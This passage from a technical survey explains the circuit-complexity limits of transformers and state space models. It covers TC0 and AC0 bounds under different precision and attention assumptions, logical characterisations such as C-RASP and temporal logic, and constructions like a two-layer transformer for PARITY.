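Most operations are easy to compute on numbers this short. A function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a complete table of its values. The circuit has an AND gate for each possible input that outputs 1 only on that input, and an OR gate for each output bit that combines the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates on the inputs, the depth is 3. The same construction works for products, quotients and exponentials, and it uses no majority gates.

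The sum over positions depends on n numbers at once, so it does not fit in a table, and the circuit needs MAJ gates to compute it. A decimal example shows the method. Suppose ten four-digit numbers are added one column at a time, without carrying. No column total can exceed 90, so each has at most two digits. If the totals are 38, 51, 62 and 47, from left to right, the second and fourth do not overlap when written in their places, and together they make 5147. The first and third make 38620. One ordinary addition of these two numbers then gives the answer, 43767.

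To add n binary numbers, the circuit splits them into columns log₂ n bits wide. It turns each entry v in a column into n wires, v of which carry a 1, and counts the 1s on all n² wires with MAJ gates. A column total is less than n², so it fits into two column widths, which again leaves two numbers to add. Adding these needs no MAJ gates, because an OR of ANDs can compute each carry. A position receives a carry exactly when some lower position has two 1s and every position in between has at least one.

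Networks store numbers in floating point, as m · 2ᵉ. With log precision, the exponent e has a polynomial range, so the circuit can shift all n numbers to a common scale, add them as integers of polynomial length, and round the total back to c log₂ n bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, put these pieces together and count the depth. Let D be the depth of the summing circuit. A table of depth 3 turns each token and its position into the first vector. Each layer then takes five steps:

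1. Tables compute the scores for all pairs of positions at once, including the exponential (depth 3).
2. Summing circuits add up the scores for each position (depth D).
3. Tables divide each score by that total and multiply the result by a value vector (depth 3).
4. Summing circuits add up the weighted vectors (depth D).
5. Tables apply the feedforward network and any normalisation (depth 3).

A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + d(9 + 2D). For twelve layers, the depth is 111 + 24D, regardless of input length.

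The circuit's size is polynomial in n but enormous. In this model, each vector has c log₂ n bits. The table for one score takes two vectors as input, so it needs about n²ᶜ gates, and each attention head has n² scores. The feedforward table takes the old vector and the output of every head as input. With twelve heads and c = 1, that is about n¹³ gates at each of the n positions, or about 10⁴² gates for a thousand tokens. The proof only requires that the exponent stay fixed as n grows.

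The proof also has to show that the circuits are uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal pad all tables of the same type to the same size, so that a machine can work out the address of any gate from a few counters, which fit in logarithmic memory. The machine must also fill in the tables, so the network's functions have to be computable in little memory. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), by the same two researchers, strengthened the result to DLOGTIME-uniformity.

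### What if the numbers are longer?

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves the same bound for numbers with polynomially many bits, which shows that the limit does not come from log precision. A lookup table for such numbers would be exponentially large, so the circuit has to compute the arithmetic directly.

The summing circuit can multiply two long numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them, as in the school method. A dot product is a fixed number of such multiplications followed by a few additions. Multiplying n numbers together is much harder. The circuit cannot multiply them in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on, because that takes about log n rounds.

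Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform TC0 circuits can divide and can multiply n numbers of n bits each. To multiply, the circuit finds the remainders of all the factors modulo many small primes, multiplies the remainders separately for each prime, and converts the results back into one number. Modulo a small prime, multiplication turns into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The product 2 · 6 · 5 is therefore 3² · 3³ · 3⁵ = 3¹⁰. Because 3⁶ is 1, this equals 3⁴, which is 4. The summing circuit can add the n exponents. Beame, Cook and Hoover had found the main idea in 1986, but their circuits needed a polynomial-time machine to generate them.

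With this result, a circuit can compute a power series in constant depth by computing all the powers in parallel and then adding the terms. For division, it can use the series 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …. If the circuit first scales the divisor by a power of 2 to lie between ½ and 1, then u is at most ½, and each extra term adds at least one bit of accuracy.

For the exponential of x, Chiang writes x = k ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r is between 0 and ln 2. Then

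eˣ = 2ᵏ · (1 + r + r²/2! + r³/3! + …)

and multiplying by 2ᵏ only changes the exponent of a floating-point number. For x = 3, k is 4 and r is about 0.2274. The first four terms add up to 1.2552, which gives 20.084, and the true value is 20.086. The number of terms needed grows in proportion to the number of bits.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by the square root of their variance plus a small constant. The vector has a fixed number of entries, so the only new operation is the square root, which has a power series too. Chiang requires the constant to be positive, as it is in practice, because otherwise the network could divide by numbers arbitrarily close to zero, which would magnify small errors without limit. The feedforward step needs only multiplication, addition and ReLU, which only requires checking a sign bit.

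Floating-point sums also become harder, because the exponents can now be so far apart that no common scale of polynomial length exists. Chiang groups the numbers into clusters with nearby exponents and adds each cluster exactly. The cluster with the largest total determines the answer unless that total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, in which case the sign of the second-largest total determines the rounding direction.

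| Operation | Log precision | Polynomially many bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or comparing two numbers; ReLU | No MAJ gates | No MAJ gates |
| Multiplying two numbers (dot products, feedforward step) | No MAJ gates | MAJ gates |
| Exponential, division, square root | No MAJ gates | MAJ gates |
| Sum over n positions | MAJ gates | MAJ gates |

Chiang also extended the bound to some transformers that compute with exact real numbers. Rounding errors grow by at most a polynomial factor across a fixed number of layers, so a circuit with enough bits of precision can approximate the final output to within 2 to the power −nᵏ, for any fixed k. If the exact output is always further than this from the threshold between accepting and rejecting, the circuit gives the same answer as the transformer. The theorem does not cover transformers whose outputs come closer to the threshold.

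### From one position to an average

The first results were for hard attention, a simplification in which each position copies the vector with the highest score instead of averaging. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses a proof similar to the random restrictions that Furst, Saxe and Sipser applied to PARITY. Layer by layer, the proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of every head. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. The network therefore cannot recognise PARITY, because flipping any of the other unfixed symbols changes the correct answer but not the output. For a similar reason, it cannot recognise the Dyck languages. The proof holds for any functions inside the network and any numerical precision.

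For softmax, the usual form of attention, Hahn proved the weaker result that a single symbol has less and less influence on the output as the input gets longer, so the network's confidence on languages such as PARITY falls. The network can still classify every input correctly. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that does this for PARITY.

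*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) placed the hard-attention networks in AC0. These networks may use arbitrary real numbers, which the proof first removes by replacing each vector with a record of where it came from. At the start, the record is the symbol, its position and the input length. Each layer then adds one copied record for each head. With two heads and three layers, the final record contains 27 initial records, which take 594 bits for an input of a thousand bits. The number of bits grows only with log n, so tables can compute everything from the records.

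The scores can be arbitrary real numbers too, but only their order matters, so the proof replaces them with ranks. The circuit can then find the position with the highest score and copy its record without counting. It compares all pairs of scores at once, and one AND gate per position checks whether that position wins all its comparisons. A few more gates break ties in favour of the leftmost position and do the copying.

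The argument fails if attention averages the tied positions. An average can depend on any subset of the n positions, and there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the records no longer fit into O(log n) bits. Averaging also lets the network compute MAJORITY, which is outside AC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith dealt with this case, which they call saturated attention and others call average-hard attention. They restricted the numbers to fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. Adding n of these increases the number of bits by only a constant factor and about 2 log₂ n, so the numbers remain short through any fixed number of layers, and TC0 circuits can do the averaging. Their proof did not extend to softmax, because the exponential of a number can need many more bits than the number itself.

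Their circuits were also non-uniform. Strobl (2023) made them uniform in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, and Merrill and Sabharwal covered softmax by assuming log precision. Chiang later proved the bound for average-hard attention with exact fractions, which removed the restriction to short numbers. This doesn't contradict the example with prime numbers, because that example needs a layer that can compute any function, while Chiang's network has ordinary feedforward layers with fixed weights.

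### Does constant precision lead back to AC0?

Constant precision may look like the most realistic assumption because real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta list constant-precision transformers under AC0 and credit the result partly to 2024 work by Li and colleagues. Whether this result holds depends on when the network rounds.

Li and colleagues assume that the network adds n numbers one at a time and rounds after every addition. With constant precision, the running total has only finitely many possible values, so a finite automaton can compute the sum. Each addition preserves order, so if one total is larger than another before the step, it cannot be smaller afterwards. An order-preserving step cannot rearrange a set of totals, so the automaton contains no nontrivial groups, and AC0 circuits can simulate it.

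If the network instead adds the numbers exactly and rounds only the result, it can count. A sum of +1s and −1s keeps its sign after rounding, and the sign is enough to recognise MAJORITY. In 2023 Chiang, Cholak and Pillay translated constant-precision transformers into a logic that can count positions. Strobl and colleagues describe this logic as a tighter bound than TC0, but it is not contained in AC0.

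Constant precision also makes uniform attention difficult, because each of n positions should get a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. Most researchers therefore use log precision.

| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position | Any | AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| Average-hard | Logarithmic | TC0 | Merrill and colleagues; Strobl (uniform) |
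| Average-hard | Exact fractions, ordinary layers | Uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| Average-hard | Exact fractions, arbitrary functions | None: every language is possible | Merrill and colleagues |
| Softmax | Constant, rounding after each addition | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | Constant, rounding only the total | TC0 | Chiang, Cholak and Pillay |
| Softmax | Logarithmic | Uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
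| Softmax | Polynomial | Uniform TC0 | Chiang |

These are upper bounds. Whether transformers can recognise everything in these classes is a separate question.

### The parallelism tradeoff

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer in the table with a TC0 or AC0 bound can solve the S5 word problem or evaluate every Boolean formula. Chiang points out that a softmax transformer can still check whether a formula's brackets match, since this amounts to recognising a Dyck language. Assuming instead that L ≠ P, Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers cannot solve a problem closer to linguistics, which is to decide whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string. This is harder than recognising any one context-free language, because the grammar is part of the input and may contain rules that erase placeholders.

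Some limits on transformers do not depend on any conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with only plus signs. Log-precision transformers therefore cannot compute it either. This conclusion requires the uniform version of the bound, because no one has ruled out non-uniform TC0 circuits for the permanent.

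The parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale also puts them in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, and suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

Merrill and Sabharwal present this as speculation, and how convincing it is depends on what "as parallel" means. The circuit construction works for any network with a fixed number of parallel steps, as long as TC0 circuits can carry out each step. It does not apply to a network whose number of steps grows with log n. Such a network could still train quickly and might solve problems in NC1 that a transformer cannot. They also mention, without evidence, that the limits could help learning by leaving fewer hypotheses to choose from.

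### What do the models leave out?

Most of the simplifications make the mathematical transformer more powerful than a real one, so they do not weaken the upper bound. The proofs allow numerical precision to grow with input length, while real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number. Merrill and Sabharwal allow any scoring and feedforward functions that can be computed in little memory, which covers residual connections and layer normalisation. Masking later positions only removes wires from the circuit.

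If position vectors could be arbitrary, they could contain the answers to an undecidable problem. Hao and colleagues mention encodings that list the Turing machines that halt. The uniform bounds therefore require that a simple procedure can compute the position vectors, and the standard encodings meet this condition at log precision.

Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out tokenisation, the step that splits text into words and word fragments. A real model receives a string of 0s and 1s as separate symbols only if its tokeniser splits it that way. Models also usually sample their next token from a probability distribution, whereas the theory uses a fixed rule to accept or reject.

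The TC0 bound applies to a single pass through the network. Its most important omission is that chatbots read their own output, so a model that writes intermediate steps makes many passes.

The bound is also asymptotic. It implies that no single transformer can solve certain problems at every length, but it does not give the length at which a particular model will start to fail. A large model could solve the S5 word problem at every length that fits in its context window without contradicting any of these theorems.

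### Lower bounds without conjectures

Researchers have tried to find more concrete limits by treating attention as communication, as Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou did for a single layer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). Suppose the input lists everyone's manager and everyone's doctor, and ends with a question about who the doctor of Anna's manager is. The layer has to combine information from both lists at the last position in one step. That position receives information from the list of doctors only as a few weighted sums, whose size in bits depends on the network and not on the length of the list. The layer also has to compute the position's query before it has identified the manager. If the list is long enough, the sums cannot contain the doctor of every possible manager, so the layer sometimes gives a wrong answer.

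With two layers this task is easy, because the first can find the manager and the second the doctor. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) generalised the problem to any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of L + 1 lookups in which each result determines where to look next. They proved that a decoder, a transformer in which positions see only earlier positions, must be large to solve it with L layers. The product Hdp of the number of heads H, their dimension d and the precision p must exceed n to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do one lookup per layer, so it can solve the task with a size that grows only polylogarithmically.

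The proof assigns each input table to a player. In each layer, a player sends everything it knows to the players earlier in the input, and they reply with short messages, which stand for the weighted sums of attention. The earlier players then forget what they were sent, because a decoder's positions cannot store anything about later ones. The input lists the tables in reverse order, so the table for the last lookup comes first, and its player never learns which entry will be needed. Chen and colleagues show by induction that after each layer, many different versions of the early tables would have produced the same replies. After L layers, two of these versions still differ in the entry that the task asks for. The final position gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

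Chen and colleagues describe this as the first unconditional lower bound for multi-layer decoders, but the bound is very small. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem rules out a decoder with Hdp = 1,000 only for inputs of at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. Its value is mainly theoretical. It proves that adding a layer or writing out intermediate steps can exponentially reduce the width needed. It does not identify a problem that transformers fail to solve at every depth.

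The proof also does not apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input. An encoder needs only about log L layers for the same task, because the positions inside the tables can combine lookups in pairs before the final position retrieves the result.

The best known lower bounds for TC0 circuits show that some problems need slightly more than n wires. Simulating even one attention layer takes at least n² wires, so these bounds place no limit on what transformers, including encoders, can compute. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved their wire bound for PARITY, which is easy even for a small decoder.

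Proving a lower bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit theory. Chen and colleagues consider circuits made of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. MAJ gates are symmetric, and so are gates that compute PARITY. Attention heads can fetch and average the inputs of such a gate, and later layers can recover the count and look up the output, so an encoder with 6L layers can simulate any symmetric circuit of depth L. If the circuit has s wires, Hdp only needs to be about (s/n)².

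The simulation allows the encoder's weights to differ between positions. If the weights are the same everywhere, a small encoder has so few parameters that standard arguments already produce a problem it cannot solve, but we learn nothing about attention from these arguments. If the weights can vary, a proof that 18-layer encoders need Hdp of at least n^ε for some explicit problem would also show that symmetric circuits of depth three need about n^(1 + ε/2) wires to solve that problem. No one can currently prove a non-trivial bound for such circuits, even when they have only O(n) wires.

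## Which languages inside TC0 can a transformer recognise?

PARITY and every Dyck language are in TC0, but membership in TC0 does not guarantee that a transformer can recognise a language. To find out which languages transformers can recognise, researchers match each version of the transformer with a logic whose formulas define exactly the languages that version recognises. The versions differ mainly in how attention works and when the network rounds its numbers. Several of the matching logics are much weaker than TC0, and the known ways to reach all of TC0 use extra width or blank tokens.

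### Formulas about positions

First-order logic over strings uses variables that stand for positions. A formula can test which symbol is at a position, compare two positions with <, and combine tests with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It can also use the quantifiers ∃x, "there is a position x", and ∀x, "for every position x". For example, this formula defines the strings over a and b with no two b's in a row:

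¬∃x ∃y [ b(x) ∧ b(y) ∧ x < y ∧ ¬∃z (x < z ∧ z < y) ]

The part in square brackets is true if positions x and y both hold a b, x comes before y, and no position lies between them. In abba, x = 2 and y = 3 make it true, so the whole formula is false. In abab, the b's are at positions 2 and 4, with position 3 between them, so the formula is true.

A circuit can evaluate any such formula in constant depth, with an OR gate over all n positions for each ∃ and an AND gate for each ∀. McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that first-order logic with < as the only relation between positions defines exactly the star-free languages.

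### Attention to a single position

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proved that hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the languages that this logic can define, if each position can attend only to earlier ones and the transformer has no position vectors.

Two layers are enough to recognise the example language. In the first layer, all earlier positions get the same score and ties go to the rightmost, so each position copies the symbol just before it. If a position holds a b and copies another b, it marks a violation. In the second layer, the last position attends to an earlier violation if there is one.

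The general proof uses linear temporal logic, which Hans Kamp showed in 1968 to be equivalent to first-order logic on strings. The logic's main operator, "φ since ψ", is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true everywhere in between. One attention head can compute it by attending to the most recent earlier position where φ is false or ψ is true, and checking whether ψ is true there.

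The proof of the converse resembles Hao and colleagues' argument about copied records. Without position vectors, the number of possible vectors does not grow with the input length, and a formula can define the set of positions that hold each vector.

Small changes to the design change which languages the transformer recognises. With sine and cosine position vectors of rational frequency, which encode each position modulo some fixed number, it recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0, including the language of even-length strings. If a position can attend to itself, as in most real transformers, this model recognises only the star-free languages in which repeating a symbol doesn't affect whether a string belongs. The language of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbbab, qualifies, but (ab)*, the language of ab repeated any number of times, does not.

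### Softmax attention with rounded numbers

With fixed precision, spreading attention over many positions, as softmax does, can make a transformer less powerful. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied transformers that round every number to one of a fixed set of values, again without position vectors and with attention only to earlier positions. These transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in temporal logic with a single temporal operator, P, which means "at some earlier position". For instance, the formula P(b ∧ P a) defines the strings in which some b comes after some a.

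The upper bound follows from rounding. Attention weights add up to 1 and the smallest ones round to zero, so the weighted sum has a bounded number of nonzero terms, and a formula can list all the cases.

The same rounding makes it hard for the network to compute P. A head that looks for earlier a's fails once there are too many, because all its weights round to zero. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The first layer marks an a if its head finds another a before it. That head stops working after a fixed number of a's, so the number of marks is limited and a head in the second layer can find them reliably. The network computes P by checking whether either head has found anything.

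These languages are also the ones whose smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The language (ab)* is outside the class because its automaton alternates between two states. Li and Cotterell prove that a formula with K nested operators cannot distinguish K copies of ab from the same string with one more a at the end.

The class is also not closed under reversal, since it contains the language of strings that begin with b but not the language of strings that end with b. The second language is excluded because, by convention, the network answers at an extra end marker, from which it can look back at earlier symbols but cannot single out the latest one. If it answered at the last symbol, recognising strings that end with b would be trivial.

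Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on twelve languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They counted a language as learned if at least one of 15 runs reached 100% accuracy. The transformers learned all five languages inside the class and none of the seven outside it. On those seven, the best run's accuracy ranged from 52.1% on PARITY to 90.0%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, learned all twelve.

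Rounding cannot explain this striking match, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position without any weight being rounded to zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these networks learn in training than of what they could express at such lengths.

Similar results for other designs followed in 2026. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers that have a separate encoder and write their output token by token recognise exactly the commutative star-free languages. Whether a string belongs to such a language depends only on how many times each symbol occurs, counted up to a fixed cap. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) and *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) apply temporal logic to rotary position encodings and to attention limited to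 nearby positions.

### Majority and C-RASP

A logic for TC0 must be able to count. With the majority quantifier M, the formula Mx φ(x) is true if φ(x) is true for more than half of all positions x, so Mx 1(x) defines MAJORITY. To do arithmetic on positions, the logic also needs the relation BIT(x, y), which is true if the y-th binary digit of x is 1. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that first-order logic with majority and BIT defines exactly DLOGTIME-uniform TC0.

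Every log-precision transformer translates into this logic, but translating the logic back into transformers is difficult. A formula with k variables can refer to k positions at once, so it can have a different truth value for each of nᵏ combinations of positions, while a transformer has only n vectors per layer in which to store these values.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, avoid the problem by using a language, C-RASP, in which every value belongs to one position. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a truth value or a whole number for every position i. A line can test the symbol at i; combine earlier truth values with "and" and "not"; add, subtract or compare earlier numbers; or count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true. The program accepts if its last line is true at the last position.

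The following program recognises Dyck-1. The right-hand columns show its values on)(, where 1 means true and 0 false.

| Line | What it computes at position i | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Number of ( up to i | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closes | Number of ) up to i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation | Opens < Closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violations | Number of positions up to i with a Violation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
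| Matched | Violations = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | Opens = Closes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept | Matched and Balanced | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing brackets, so its final balance is zero, but the third bracket is a closing bracket with no opening bracket to match. The violation count stays at 1 from then on, so the program rejects the string.

Yang and Chiang show how to turn any C-RASP program into an ordinary softmax transformer. Attention with equal weights computes averages, so with a start marker before the string, a count C at position i becomes C/(i + 1). Comparisons still work because both sides have the same denominator. The transformer has one layer for each level of nested counting, which makes two for Dyck-1. C-RASP can also express aⁿbⁿcⁿ by checking the order of the letters and comparing their totals.

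Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that C-RASP is exactly as expressive as transformers that round everything to fixed precision except the sums inside attention. Li and Cotterell's transformers round those sums too, which is why the two results on "fixed precision" differ. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) connects the two results by showing that C-RASP programs that may only add up counts and compare them with constants have exactly the power of the logic with P. Such a program can check whether a string has at least three a's but not whether it has more a's than b's.

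C-RASP has become the standard way to describe what decoder-only transformers can do, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), partly because it also helps predict which tasks they learn to do on inputs longer than those in their training data.

### What C-RASP cannot express

Yang and Chiang suspected that Dyck-2 is outside C-RASP but did not prove it. The method *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* uses to study depth can prove it, and can also prove that PARITY is outside C-RASP.

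A bit string can be drawn as a path on a grid, with one step to the right for each 0 and one step up for each 1. A comparison of counts, such as "twice the number of 0s is at most three times the number of 1s", is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. If a large square is divided into K × K smaller squares, each line passes through at most 2K − 1 of them. So if a program makes m such comparisons and K is at least 2m, at least one small square has no line through it. As long as the path stays in that square, the results of all m comparisons stay the same.

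The program may also count how often these comparisons were true. Inside the small square, each new symbol adds a fixed amount to such a count, so comparisons between these counts again correspond to straight lines. We divide the square again and repeat the argument for each level of nesting. If the first square was large enough, the truth value of every line of the program in the last square depends only on the current symbol.

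Let p be a string whose path leads to the bottom left corner of this last square. The program gives the same answer on p0 and p10, because both strings end in 0 and their paths end inside the square. But p10 has one more 1 than p0, so the program is wrong about the parity of one of them.

For Dyck-2, the two directions stand for ( and [, so p consists of opening brackets. Inside the last square, the program cannot distinguish p([ from p[(, because every count is the same after both. If each is followed by ]) and then the brackets that close p, the first string is correctly nested and the second is not, because it contains [(]). The program still gives the same answer on both.

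A variant of the argument shows that C-RASP cannot recognise the language of strings with no two b's in a row. It uses a prefix p made of the blocks a and ab, so that p contains no double b, and compares p followed by abab, which is in the language, with p followed by aabb, which is not. C-RASP and first-order logic with < therefore each recognise languages that the other cannot.

C-RASP cannot express PARITY, partly because it counts in only one direction. Lin and Barcelo note that a logic that counts both before and after a position can express it, because the number of 1s is odd exactly when some 1 has as many 1s before it as after it.

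The table compares the three exact results for transformers without position vectors.

| Language | Single-position attention | Softmax, everything rounded | Softmax, sums not rounded (C-RASP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some b after some a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (ab)* | Yes | No | Yes |
| No two b's in a row | Yes | No | No |
| PARITY | No | No | No |
| S5 word problem | No | No | No |
| MAJORITY; Dyck-1 | No | No | Yes |
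| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | No | No | Yes |
| Dyck-2 | No | No | No |

The first five languages are regular, and every column includes some of them but not others. The last column also includes the context-sensitive language aⁿbⁿcⁿ but excludes a language that a very small automaton can recognise, so the Chomsky hierarchy does not explain the pattern. Circuit classes do not explain it either, since the language with no two b's in a row is in AC0 and MAJORITY is not. The S5 word problem is outside all three classes, and this does not depend on any conjecture, because the problem is equivalent to PARITY on strings that use only the identity and one fixed swap.

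The equivalence with C-RASP also does not take size into account. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) studies a task in which the current input determines which earlier information to retrieve. C-RASP has no direct way to match a query with a key, so the number of counts it needs grows exponentially with the task's size parameter. This is a weakness of C-RASP as a description of attention, which works by matching queries with keys.

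### A transformer for PARITY

A softmax transformer with suitable position vectors can recognise PARITY, and Chiang and Cholak's 2022 construction needs only two layers. Let the start marker be position 0, N the number of positions including the marker, and k the number of 1s. The position vector at i contains i/N and a number that is +1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd.

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives every position the value k/N. The start marker contributes 1/N in the same way.
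2. The feedforward network computes [ReLU(i − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(i − k) + ReLU(i − k − 1)] / N. This is 1/N at position i = k and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to even positions and another to odd positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is even and negative if k is odd.

For example, 1011 has three 1s, so only position 3 has a non-zero value after the second step. Since 3 is odd, the final difference is negative, and the network accepts.

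The network gives the right answer at every length, but its margin is tiny. Position k holds the value 1/N and receives about 1/N of the attention, so the margin shrinks like 1/N² and is around a millionth for a thousand symbols. Chiang and Cholak use layer normalisation to enlarge it. The network must also distinguish k/N from (k + 1)/N, because an error of one position reverses the answer. Li and Cotterell point out that fixed precision cannot always represent such position vectors.

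Gradient descent does not seem to find solutions like this one. Lin and Barcelo say it is extremely difficult to train a transformer to high accuracy on PARITY, even though suitable weights exist.

### What more layers add

Each additional layer lets C-RASP recognise new languages. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* proves this with strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. One layer only has access to the current symbol and the total counts, so it cannot distinguish aabb, which has two blocks, from abab, which has four. A second layer can, because it can count the a's that come after a b.

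The proof that some languages need more layers uses the grid again. Moving to a smaller square removes one level of nesting from a program. If a program had too few levels, repeating this step would reduce it to a single level that still has to distinguish different orders of the same symbols. In this result a single set of weights has to work for every input length, whereas Chen and colleagues' depth result allows the weights to depend on the length.

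The paper's theory predicts that, in its experiments, a transformer with k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. One-layer networks reached 100% accuracy on three blocks and 22% on four. Two-layer networks reached 100% on four and 51% on five. Deep networks matched the prediction less closely. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but ten-layer networks reached only 62%. Seven-layer networks reached 77% on ten blocks, one more than the predicted limit.

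### When do transformers reach all of TC0?

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers whose vector width grows polynomially with input length can recognise every language in TC0 if they have log precision, and every language in AC0 if they have constant precision.

Width helps because a vector with at least n entries can hold an entire input of length n, and attention can collect that input at one position. A feedforward network can then act as a layer of majority gates, since summing inputs and comparing the total with a threshold takes only a few ReLU units. But such a network is non-uniform, because its weights depend on the input length.

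*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) instead keeps the weights fixed and adds blank tokens after the input. With polynomially many of these padding tokens, transformers with average-hard attention and log precision recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0.

Padding solves the storage problem of formulas with several variables. For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, the transformer gets nᵏ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning the variables to positions. If the input has length 4 and the variables are x and y, there are 16 padding tokens. One of them stands for x = 2, y = 3. To test whether position x holds a b, this token attends to input position 2 and reads the symbol there. The feedforward network handles "and", "or" and "not".

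To evaluate ∃x, the token for x = 2, y = 3 attends equally to the four tokens with y = 3 and averages their truth values. If the average is above zero, the formula holds for some x. For a majority quantifier, the average must exceed ½. One layer is enough for each level of the formula, so the number of layers does not depend on the input length.

The relation BIT was the main obstacle in earlier attempts. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid it with a majority quantifier over pairs of positions, which can express BIT by itself. The transformer then only needs to average over two variables at once.

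The construction uses a lot of padding. The formula for "no two b's in a row" has three variables, so a direct translation would need a billion blank tokens for an input of a thousand symbols. The construction also relies on average-hard attention, which softmax can approximate up to any given length, but the approximation fails on longer inputs.

Padding also lets transformers use reductions, which translate one problem into another, as in Barrington's theorem. The translated string can be much longer than the original, and an ordinary transformer has too few token positions to hold it. A padded transformer can set aside one block of blank tokens for each symbol of the translation. Its first layers compute these symbols in parallel, and its later layers solve the translated problem, attending only to the final token of each block.

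A padded transformer that solves one complete problem can therefore be extended to solve every problem in the class, as long as it can also compute the translations. Merrill and Sabharwal use this to determine exactly which problems padded transformers can solve when they repeat their layers.

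## Do state space models escape the limit?

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that, with a fixed number of layers, the state space models S4 and Mamba recognise only languages in TC0, just like transformers. This limit holds even though state space models look well suited to state tracking, since they carry a state from one token to the next, much as a finite automaton does. Albert Gu and colleagues argued in 2021 that linear models of this kind can simulate general recurrent networks, but their argument needs an unlimited number of layers. Some newer designs can still train in parallel and, if TC0 ≠ NC1, go beyond TC0. They differ from S4 and Mamba in the matrix Aₜ, which determines how each token changes the state.

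### Why S4 and Mamba stay in TC0

Unrolling the recurrence gives the state after token i as a sum over all the tokens so far:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ xⱼ

A circuit can compute each Bⱼxⱼ separately and add up the terms, as it does for attention. The only new difficulty is multiplying up to n matrices.

In Mamba, every Aₜ is diagonal, so it multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own number, called a gate. Multiplying these matrices together only requires multiplying the gates for each coordinate, and the circuits of Hesse, Allender and Barrington can multiply n numbers in constant depth.

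S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so the circuit only needs powers of A. Every d × d matrix satisfies a polynomial equation of degree d, so any power of A can be written as a linear combination of I, A, …, Aᵈ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) satisfies A² = A + I, so A⁵ = 5A + 3I. The coefficients 5 and 3 are those of the remainder 5x + 3 when x⁵ is divided by x² − x − 1, and TC0 circuits can divide polynomials.

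Neither method works if the matrices differ from token to token and are not diagonal. A 5 × 5 matrix can represent any shuffle of five cups, so a TC0 circuit that could multiply n arbitrary matrices could also solve the S5 word problem, which would make TC0 equal NC1. Assuming the classes differ, no S4 or Mamba model with log precision and a fixed number of layers can solve that problem for inputs of every length.

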